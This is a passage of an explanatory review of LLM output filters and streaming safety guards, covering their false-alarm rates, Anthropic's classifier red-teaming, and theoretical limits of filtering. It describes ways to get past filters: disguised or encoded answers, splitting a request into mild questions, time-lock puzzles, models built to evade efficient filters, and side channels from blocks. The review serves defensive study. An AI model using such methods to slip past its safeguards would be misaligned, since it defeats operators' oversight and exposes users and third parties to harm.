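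Averages are misleading here too, because a user can ask again. DeepSeek's blocked answers varied more in length than its complete ones, and someone who asks five times can keep the longest. More importantly, if an output filter acts in only half the runs and the runs are independent, two further attempts give a 75% chance of getting at least one complete answer past it. Ablove and colleagues also got a relevant answer past the filters for every question that an output filter had blocked.

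For long procedures, then, the answers that a filter misses altogether are a bigger problem than the fragments that escape before it acts.

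## Whether a filter can judge an unfinished answer

Operators can hold text back until a filter approves it, but this works only if the filter can recognise forbidden text in a prefix, the part of the answer written so far. If filters could do that from the first few words, operators would barely have to choose between speed and safety. Filters come close to this for fixed patterns, such as banned words or access keys. They do worse with rules about meaning, because the same opening can lead to a harmless or a harmful answer.

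### Matching fixed patterns

The simplest way to check a stream for patterns is to search the whole answer so far each time a chunk arrives. This finds every pattern on the list, but the filter may reread the opening of a long answer hundreds of times. A faster filter reads only the new chunk and records how much of each pattern it has already matched. If that record leaves out something a full search would find, the two filters may block at different chunks.

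*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) proves that a filter can take this shortcut and still make the same decision as a full rescan at every release point. In Frost's system, each rule has two patterns, and the filter blocks the answer once both have appeared anywhere in it.

Whole words cause most of the difficulty. A rule about "color" should ignore "colors", but when a chunk ends straight after "color", the filter can't know which word it has. Frost's example is a rule that blocks any answer containing both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The answer arrives in four chunks:

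| New chunk | Answer so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s" and a space | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color" and a space | colors color | Yes, for good | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, for good | Yes, for now | Withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" counts as a match because nothing follows it. The "s" then cancels the match. In the third chunk, a space follows the word and confirms the match. The fourth chunk satisfies the rest of the rule, so the server never sends "shape". A filter that had permanently recorded the first match would wrongly block "colors shape", which breaks no rule.

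Frost's proof shows, one character at a time, that the filter's record always gives the same result as a fresh search of the prefix. Both filters therefore find the same patterns at the end of every chunk, and since they apply the rules in the same order, they block at the same chunk. Frost also shows that rereading a fixed amount of earlier text, as NVIDIA's software does with its 50-token overlap, can't achieve this for every pattern, because a pattern may allow any amount of text between its first and last words.

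Frost tested versions in two programming languages against the full rescan, splitting the test texts into chunks at random and splitting sample violations at every possible character. The results matched in all 101,653 cases with the company's own rules and all 100,345 with a public set of substitute rules.

The shortcut saves the most time when chunks are small. For an answer of 16,384 characters sent 8 at a time, it took 38 milliseconds in total, while rescanning took 770. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, taking 12 milliseconds compared with 29 for the shortcut. A model takes many seconds to write that much text, so with fixed patterns even the slower method would barely delay the answer.

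Frost proved that the filter follows its list of rules, but says plainly that this doesn't show the list would keep anyone safe. The company's list has only four rules, and forbidden text in wording they don't cover gets through. Frost founded the company that makes the tested product, and reports no independent reproduction of the results.

The decision can also depend on where the chunks end. The filter passes "color shapes" if "shapes" arrives in one piece, but if "shape" arrives first, it blocks the answer before the "s" arrives, even though the full text breaks no rule. A full rescan at that point would wrongly block it too, so the proof holds, but an operator could see the same text pass one time and fail the next. Ending every chunk at a space would prevent this.

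Part of an access key split across chunks can still leak, because withholding the final chunk doesn't retract the earlier ones. An operator could prevent that by combining Frost's method with Netresearch's practice of always keeping the last 128 bytes on the server.

### Openings that could go either way

A filter cannot enforce a rule against dangerous instructions by matching a pattern. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer there may block a legitimate chemistry explanation, while waiting for more text may let the procedure reach the user.

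Filters trained on finished answers judge unfinished ones badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to classify complete answers as harmful or harmless. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless answers. When they ran the same model on each answer as it was being generated, it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones. It still caught 98% of the harmful answers, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from false alarms.

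Part of the explanation is that a filter that checks an answer repeatedly has more chances to be wrong. If each check of a harmless answer has a false-alarm rate *f*, and the checks are independent, then over *n* checks:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each check wrongly flags harmless text 1% of the time and the checks are independent, a filter that runs 20 checks per answer stops 18% of harmless answers. Lowering that to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per check. Real checks are not independent, because each prefix contains all the text of the one before, so a filter that accepts one prefix is likely to accept the next. The true figure should therefore be lower than 18%, but it will usually be higher than the 1% measured for a single check.

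Several teams have built streaming guards, which are output filters designed to judge unfinished answers. The guards differ mainly in how much text they read before each decision.

### Judging every token

Li and colleagues built a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as the model writes it. To train it, they assembled about 29,000 questions paired with answers in which the harmful tokens were marked.

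Marking that many answers by hand would have been very expensive, so a language model labelled each sentence. The researchers then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. This is crude, since an innocent word like "kitchen" gets marked if it appears in a sentence about making poison. They also tried two subtler methods, but found the resulting labels less reliable.

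The guard stops an answer once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. In the tests, raising that threshold increased precision (the share of stopped answers that really were harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but lowered recall (the share of harmful answers that the guard stopped) from about 99% to 91%. The researchers suggest a low threshold for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

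Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The guard's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was above 95% at all three sizes tested, about as high as that of filters that read the whole answer. The 7-billion-parameter version wrongly stopped only about 2% of harmless answers, so training on partial text had largely eliminated the false alarms in this test.

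The guard stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. In a 500-token answer, that is 90 tokens, or about 70 words, which an application that sends text live has already shown the user. The stopping point varied widely. The guard stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens, but almost a fifth ran past 30%.

With a hold-back buffer of 20 tokens, the server would still have released the first 70 of those 90 tokens before the guard decided. The 18% figure can't show whether any of them were harmful, because it is measured from the start of the answer rather than from the first harmful word.

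The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team that also judges every token. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode), which is useful because a medical service and a school will disagree about what counts as harmful. The team says the streaming guard performs only modestly worse than the team's version for finished answers.

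### Judging a sentence at a time

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that a single token carries too little meaning to judge and that waiting for the finished answer is too late. In their system, a buffer holds back new text until the next punctuation mark. The guard, also called SentGuard, then checks everything written so far while the model keeps writing, and the server releases the held text only if it passes.

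The pieces called "sentences" can be shorter than full sentences, because they end at commas as well as full stops. They average about 10 tokens, so two of them come to roughly 15 words.

This design almost eliminates the delay from checking. One check takes 36 milliseconds, and even a model writing 160 tokens a second takes longer than that to produce the next piece. In a simulation with 16 pieces per answer, the checks added 36 milliseconds in total, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model paused for each one. The user still has to wait for the first piece, but at 50 tokens a second that takes a fifth of a second.

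Yu and colleagues built a training set called StreamSafe, with about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. It marks the sentence where each harmful answer first becomes harmful, so the guard can learn to pass the text before it and flag the text after it. On one test set, adding the partial answers to the training data raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

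The splitting rule is a weak point for confidential data because it makes no exception for decimal points. It would cut a budget figure such as "£4.2 m" after "£4.", and the server might release the 4 before the guard received the rest. It would also cut web addresses and program code in odd places. Proper sentence detection would fix this fairly easily.

### Measuring a streaming guard

Yu and colleagues use two main measures. Detection within *k* sentences is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags by the end of sentence *k*. The streaming false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags even once. Counting a single flag is the right standard for an operator who stops an answer at the first flag. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the same standard when it compares streaming guards.

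SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, with a streaming false-positive rate of 7.41%. Both figures are plain averages over five test sets, and results vary a good deal between sets. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

| Test set | SentGuard: caught within one sentence | SentGuard: caught within two | SentGuard: false positives | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught within two | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false positives |
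|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | about 4.8% (worked out from the average) | 36.9% | 12.6% |

SentGuard had both its best detection rate and its worst false-positive rate on Safe-RLHF, where it caught almost all harmful answers but also stopped about one harmless answer in seven. On StreamSafe, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, SentGuard caught barely half of the harmful cases in the first sentence. This is unsurprising, since reasoning often begins by restating the question.

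Yu and colleagues were testing their own guard, SentGuard, and they also built its training data and one of the five test sets. They counted its "uncertain" verdicts as unsafe, which favours early detection. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores poorly on WildGuardTest in their table but does well on test data that the Qwen team published. An operator choosing between the two would learn more from testing both guards on a few hundred of its own chatbot's answers than from either set of figures.

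### Judging the question instead of the answer

A guard can catch 90% of harmful answers within 15 words only if most of them are clearly harmful, or clearly going to be, almost from the start. Harmful answers in the test sets usually are, so a guard can score well by relying on the question and hardly using the answer.

Lenin and colleagues found this fault in their own guard. Of the 144,721 harmful answers in its first training set, 98% were harmful from the first token, so training did little to teach the guard to detect when an answer turns harmful. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one harmful. The guard judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

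A guard like this is in effect an input filter that acts late. It stops a good refusal or a sensible safety warning because the question was alarming. It may also pass a harmful answer to a question that seemed innocent, which is largely what output filters exist to catch.

Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard further on 106,043 answers, chosen so that about half of the harmful ones turned harmful partway through. They averaged the old and new versions to make the final guard. Its F1 over six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and it made 38% fewer false positives. Their employer, Astroware AI, publishes the guard, so these results also need an outside check.

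There is no evidence that SentGuard has the same fault. It is instructed to judge the answer rather than the question, and its training data includes safe and harmful answers to similar requests. But a high early detection rate doesn't rule out the fault, and a matched-pair test for it would be easy to run.

### Forecasting what comes next

A guard that responds only to harmful text can at best stop it as it appears. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) try to act sooner with StreamGuard, a guard that estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be.

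To train it, they took prefixes of answers and had four language models write four continuations of each. A filter for finished answers scored all 16 results between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

estimated risk = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the risk is 0.75. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it would get a high score because most continuations supply them. "The" would get a low score, even if the answer later turned out harmful. In use, StreamGuard estimates the risk directly from the prefix, within about 10 milliseconds, without writing any continuations.

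This is the only approach here that could in principle completely prevent exposure in an application that sends text live, because it can stop an answer before the model generates the forbidden part.

The gain in practice was modest. On 813 harmful answers from the Qwen team's test data, the two guards with 8 billion parameters did as follows:

| Guard | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
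| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Kavumba and colleagues counted a stop as "on time" if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, because the test data mark only that sentence, not the exact word. With live sending, the user could have received nearly all of it by then. In 91% of the cases, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the answer, so the test provides little evidence about answers that begin well and go wrong later.

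Filters are still somewhat less accurate when they read only part of the answer. Over six other test sets, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 80.4, compared with 83.6 for the Qwen team's guard for finished answers. An operator might well accept this small gap of two or three points to get an earlier warning.

Earlier warnings bring more false alarms, though. When StreamGuard was trained on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, it stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time, but its false-positive rate on harmless answers to alarming questions rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the best score lowered that rate to 4.1%, but the share of harmful answers stopped on time fell to 82.5%.

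Forecasting also stops some answers that would have been harmless. If the risk estimate of 0.75 is right, an operator who stops at that point loses a quarter of the answers with that opening unnecessarily. The estimate also depends on which models wrote the continuations. The rate of on-time stops was 93.8% when a small Llama model wrote all the continuations and 85.9% when a small Qwen model did. If an operator's own chatbot is better than those models at recovering from a bad start, the forecasts will overestimate its risk.

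Forecasting doesn't help with confidential data, because StreamGuard may predict that "The redundancy budget is" will end in a figure, but not whether this user is allowed to see that figure.

### What the false alarms add up to

Harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, which makes even a low false-positive rate expensive. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers and one in a thousand is harmful, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate for forbidden sexual content in GPT-5.6 Sol's replies. SentGuard's average rates would then give:

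- early detections: 1,000 × 90.5% = 905
- false alarms: 999,000 × 7.41% ≈ 74,000

Only about one flag in 80 would be correct. The guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly one-eightieth of its actual rate, to keep false alarms from outnumbering early detections.

This probably overstates the problem. Test sets contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects, which are the hardest to tell from harmful ones, while much ordinary traffic is about recipes and spreadsheets. Even if the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic were ten times lower, there would still be about eight false alarms for every early detection. An operator can also set SentGuard to stop only at "unsafe", not at "uncertain", which should reduce false alarms but delay some detections.

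A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting. ResponseGuard, described in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers when it reads them sentence by sentence, using a threshold chosen to catch harm early. According to the paper, a live service would use a stricter threshold and catch less.

The false alarms also affect some users more than others. Someone asking about pastry will rarely get one, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about a software flaw may get them every day, despite having good reasons to ask.

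### A second check before stopping

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the application responds to the flag. Stopping the answer is the harshest response, and it makes every false alarm visible to the user. The application can instead run a slower filter as a second check.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the fast guard flags a token, the second check roughly predicts the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe. The forecast can help the user by clearing an answer that mentions overdoses in order to prevent them.

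They tested this on sensitive but harmless requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had another model judge which requests ended in an unjustified refusal. With their improved fast guard alone, 28.7% did. Adding the second check cut that to 7.2%, while the share of jailbreaks that succeeded hardly changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%. With answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, the second check cut unjustified refusals from 20.9% to 9.4%.

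ResponseGuard's results also suggest that it is worth passing doubtful cases to a better method. When the half of cases in which it had the lowest confidence were passed on, its error rate on the remaining text fell from 15.3% to 4.1%. The better method still needs time to decide the cases passed to it.

The length of the second check matters because, in FreoStream, the model keeps writing while the check runs. If the application sends text live at 50 tokens a second, a two-second check would let another 100 tokens reach the user. Wang and colleagues measured only a small increase in total running time, but that figure doesn't measure how much text reaches the user during the check.

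With a hold-back buffer, the server can hold back the flagged text and everything after it until the second check finishes. In the example of a million answers, SentGuard would flag about 75,000. Users would see a two-second pause in those answers and almost no delay in the rest. About 18,600 harmless answers would still be cut off if the second check removed false alarms at the rate it did with GPT-4o, but nobody has tested this with SentGuard.

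## Whether checking everything before release is enough

If an operator holds back every answer until the filter has passed all of it, late filtering exposes nothing, but forbidden information can still get out. The filter may miss it, or may pass a series of individually harmless answers that together reveal a secret. Users can also learn something from a blocked answer, because the block shows that the answer matched one of the operator's rules.

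### A filter trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much got past two filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter checked the question, and the other checked the answer while the model was writing it.

Anthropic generated the training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model that had been trained to be helpful, but had not been trained to refuse, wrote questions on each subject, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then expanded this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and turning it into known kinds of jailbreak, and added harmless text from contractors. When a new danger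 appears, they can change the list and generate a new training set.

The output filter gives a score after every token, which estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the application stops the answer. During training, the score combined the filter's current estimate with the highest estimate it had reached so far:

score = (1 − *ω*) × current estimate + *ω* × highest estimate so far

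The weight *ω* started at 0 and rose to 1. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The third score is 0.2 when *ω* is 0 and 0.7 when *ω* is 1. The higher score is closer to how the filter works in use, because a low estimate at the third token can't restart an answer that the application stopped at the second token.

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a single lucky answer is of little use. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail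 as answers from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, none succeeded on more than five.

One report that at first seemed to show a complete bypass of the filters resulted from a programming error in the application. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, or about 95 words, after the output filter had flagged an answer. A team that tested only the filter would have missed it. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. The paper reports none in its own programme, so Anthropic may be referring to a different programme.

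The filters that the bounty hunters attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Such strict filters are hard to get past, but few customers would put up with them. The researchers therefore built a cheaper, more lenient version focused on chemical weapons. This version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The bounty hunters never attacked it, so the results don't show that one filter can both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary users.

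The researchers also used a tenth of the bounty hunters' prompts to compare different sets of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and the input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but this is weak evidence against fixing the model. The prompts were a poor test of refusals because they came from people who were trying to beat the filters and had often softened their questions to do so. Most of the improvement came from the input filter, which acts before the model writes anything, so the timing of release doesn't affect it.

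### Reading the answer together with the question

A filter that reads only the answer can't detect whether "Yes" is confidential. It is if the user asked whether the company is planning redundancies, but not if they asked whether the canteen is open. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this gap in Anthropic's first design to obtain harmful answers that looked innocent without the question.

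Such disguises make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. An amateur who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one would gain much less from the disguised answers. The drop varied a good deal, though, so attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the two filters with a single one that checks the question first, then judges it together with the answer as the answer is written. This took 50% more computation. To reduce that, the researchers first added a small filter that checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. They then replaced the small filter with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the model already produces while writing, using learned weights. The probe therefore adds almost no computation.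 In the final version, it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the application combines their two scores.

Red-teamers attacked all four designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
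|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The 2025 version added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the first design added the same, the last would add less than 1%, and few operators could still say that a good filter is too expensive.

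The gain in security from the last step is much less certain, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final design had been as weak as the one before it, and the attempts were independent, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the first design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests.

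Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The first row of the table gives a fairer comparison, in which the rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate designs do slightly better. All these rates are low. In a million queries, the final design would refuse about 500, whereas SentGuard's average error rate on its test sets would produce about 74,000 false alarms. This comparison favors Anthropic's filter, because ordinary queries rarely touch on nerve agents, while SentGuard has to judge a much wider range of harm. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report how many of the 500 refusals would be correct.

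No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the previous design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An operator should therefore expect a good filter to make attacks slow and difficult, and plan for some to succeed.

### How the probe treats an unfinished answer

Anthropic's probe also has to judge prefixes, and its training avoids a fault that ordinary training would cause. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. If every token carries the label of the whole answer, the filter learns to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing in it is. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token by how harmful the probe currently rated it:

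weight of token *t* = e^(*z*ₜ) / (sum of e^*z* over all the tokens)

Here *z* is the probe's raw score, which is negative for text that seems harmless and positive for text that seems harmful. A token with a score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe is therefore hardly penalised for rating the opening of an answer as harmless when the answer later turns harmful. In an answer that stays harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

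The probe also averages its raw scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a similar running average when deployed, so a single odd token can't stop an answer. This works well for long instructions but poorly for a password, which may end before the average has moved far enough to stop the answer. An operator that wants to catch both would need a pattern filter alongside the probe.

The researchers tested their filters on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts and counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged the answer at any point, even in its last sentence. By this count, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, though they acknowledge that the method may understate how often attacks succeed. The figure applies to an application that holds back the whole answer until the check is finished, because one that streams would already have sent everything before the flag.

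OpenAI's 2026 system cards are less useful for judging deployed filters because their main tests exclude the live safeguards. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled measures whether hidden instructions can redirect the model, not whether a filter catches forbidden text. The best evidence on error rates in real traffic is still the December 2025 trial of the final design on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a shadow deployment in which the filter judged live traffic without affecting what users received.

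### Harmless answers that add up

All these tests check whether a single answer is harmful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a single answer is the wrong thing to check, because a user can get harmful information by combining answers that are each acceptable.

Suppose a company with 1,024 employees is secretly investigating one of them. Its office assistant won't name the person but will answer general questions, such as whether the person works in the northern offices or joined before 2020. If each answer rules out half of the remaining employees, ten answers identify the person, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A filter that checks every answer in full before release would pass all ten, since none names anyone.

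To measure this, Glukhov and colleagues compare how strongly the user believes the correct answer before and after the conversation. They call the result impermissible information leakage:

leakage = *p*(after) × log₂(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

The logarithm measures how much the user's belief has grown, in bits if the base is 2 (the paper doesn't specify a base). Multiplying it by the final belief gives more weight to a rise from 10% to 90%, which leaves the user nearly certain, than to a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which leaves them far from certain, even though both are ninefold increases.

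For the investigation, the measure gives:

| Answers received | Employees still possible | Chance of naming the right one | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0 bits |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.16 bits |
| 8 | 4 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 9 | 2 | 50% | 4.5 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 bits |

More than half of the leakage comes with the last answer, even though that answer reveals no more on its own than the first. An operator watching for suspicious questions would have no particular reason to stop the conversation at the tenth.

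Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, used as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A small model sent related, milder questions to a larger model with input and output filters, then used the replies to answer the original question. With one of the small models, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 using this method and 0.43 using a standard jailbreak. The filters flagged something 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 times for the jailbreak.

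The milder questions leaked more in all four comparisons, although in one the difference could easily be due to chance. The filter was a single model with 8 billion parameters, and a multiple-choice question is much easier to answer than a real laboratory problem. The experiment shows that the effect exists, but provides little evidence of how much it would help someone build anything.

In principle, an operator can limit the total leakage by limiting how much each answer leaks. If no answer leaks more than *ε* to any user, however well informed, and the answers follow directly from the facts, then *k* answers leak at most *k* × *ε*. In the example, the best-informed user has two suspects left and gains 1 bit from the next answer, so ten answers leak at most 10 bits, as the table shows.

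If the operator wants to limit the total leak over ten questions to 1 bit, each answer may leak only 0.1 bits on average. One defence in the paper stays within such a limit by randomly giving either the real answer or nothing. Here it could give the real answer only one time in ten, so honest users would lose 90% of the assistant's usefulness on those questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee makes the assistant less useful to honest users, because they often want the same facts as the attacker.

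No company would sell an assistant that ignores nine questions out of ten. Protecting confidential data doesn't require this, because the application can keep the investigation file away from the model unless the user is entitled to read it. A user without that right then learns nothing from the file, even by asking all ten questions. Dangerous general knowledge is harder to protect because it is already in the model. But the measure counts only what the user learns, so answers that repeat what the user already knew don't add to it.

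### Two arguments that no filter can be perfect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to think that even an ideal filter couldn't catch everything, one about programs and one about codes.

Chatbots write computer programs, and an operator may want to block malicious ones. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which doesn't exist. It also rules out only a method that is always right, so a filter can still be right nearly always, or it can block every program it can't verify, including many good ones.

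Even ordinary text can convey a forbidden message in code. Suppose the user and the model share a private code in which "The weather is fine" stands for a forbidden sentence. A filter that blocks the sentence should also block its coded form, since the user learns the same thing from both. But the filter has no access to the code, and any answer it permits could stand for a forbidden one in some code. The filter can therefore guarantee that nothing forbidden gets through only by blocking every answer.

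This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The model can apply whatever code the user describes without making mistakes.
2. The user can decode the result, and the filter doesn't know how.
3. The filter reads the answer without the question.
4. The operator wants a guarantee that covers every case.

Real systems depart from all four assumptions. Claude Opus 4's lower scores under disguise show that a model can become much less accurate when it has to conceal what it is writing. Most operators would gladly accept a filter that misses one attack in a thousand. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the strict result doesn't apply to filters that read the question and answer together, although the problems with programs and combined answers remain. Anthropic's later design reads both, so the result doesn't apply to it, but it can still miss a code it doesn't recognise in the question.

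The 2023 paper also describes an extreme case of combining answers. Even a filter that permits only two different replies lets through one bit per question, so a patient user could in theory extract any text. At eight bits per character, a 12-character password would take 96 questions. Limiting the number of questions may therefore do more good here than improving the filter.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some cases a filter would take too long to recognise the forbidden text, even though it could do so given unlimited time. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set up and slow to solve.

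A tiny version of the puzzle starts with the number 2 and squares it five times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, but someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that the power 12 leaves the same remainder, 4. This shortcut saves almost no work with 33. With a number hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, someone without the factors has to do all billion in order, while the person who set the puzzle, who knows the factors, needs only a few thousand steps.

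The first theorem concerns input filters. An attacker can hide a request inside such a puzzle and make the puzzle look like ordinary text. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but a much faster filter can't tell the text from a harmless question. The theorem holds only if the filter is faster than the model, which operators want anyway because a filter as slow and expensive as the model would be hard to justify.

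The theorem about output filters is more relevant to checking before release. For any model, there could be a second one that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In the theorem, harm is decided by an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of customer.

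A leaked password or a set of laboratory instructions is different, because the user has to be able to read it for it to do harm, and a filter can read it too. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their proof shows only that such models could exist. They built theirs for the purpose and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, though they point out that some attacks in cryptography looked equally artificial before thieves used them. The theorem is a reason to be wary of a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many passwords a filter will miss.

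Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internal workings can't guarantee safety, which supports those who want to fix the model. Anthropic's probe has that access, so their conclusion neither rules it out nor shows that it is safe. The probe also makes the line between model and application less clear, because it is a safeguard added to the model but works only on numbers from inside it. A company that rents its model from another firm usually can't see those numbers and has to rely on the provider to run the probe.

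### What a block gives away

A filter can detect confidential account numbers more reliably if the application gives it a list of them. But the list creates a new leak, because every block then shows that the answer contained a number on the list.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, call this a side channel, a way for information to escape through a component around the model. They studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter that blocks code matching its training data. From the public code that the filter blocked, they inferred that GitHub had probably last collected that data in October 2021.

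They then simulated a more serious case by giving a filter 1,000 secret keys that the model had never learned. They recovered about 90% of the keys from the filter's decisions alone. This took around 340,000 queries on average, which would be detectable on a service with sensible query limits. But the keys were long and random, and confirming that a name is on a staff list could take a single query.

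Suppose 20 of the 1,024 employees are on a confidential redundancy list, and the filter blocks answers that mention anyone on it. Before asking, the temporary worker knows only that a given colleague has about a 2% chance of being on the list. If the filter catches 95% of the names on the list and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, then after a block:

chance the colleague is on the list = (0.0195 × 0.95) / (0.0195 × 0.95 + 0.9805 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

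With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the chance rises to about 97%. A more accurate filter therefore reveals more each time it blocks an answer. Withholding the text makes no difference, because the worker never needed to see it.

The remedy is to base the decision to block an answer on something the user already knows. If the application blocks every question about redundancies from people outside the personnel department, a block reveals nothing about any particular colleague. The filter then refuses more harmless questions, but it no longer needs the list of names.

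Comparing questions across accounts to detect combined answers can also leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an image-recognition system that rejected any image too similar to an earlier one, whoever had sent it. By submitting images and watching for rejections, they could tell with perfect accuracy which ones other people had already sent. A chatbot that rejected questions for resembling another user's could likewise reveal what other users had asked. Checking each account separately avoids this, but an attacker can then escape detection by spreading the questions over several accounts.

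### How much an error message should explain

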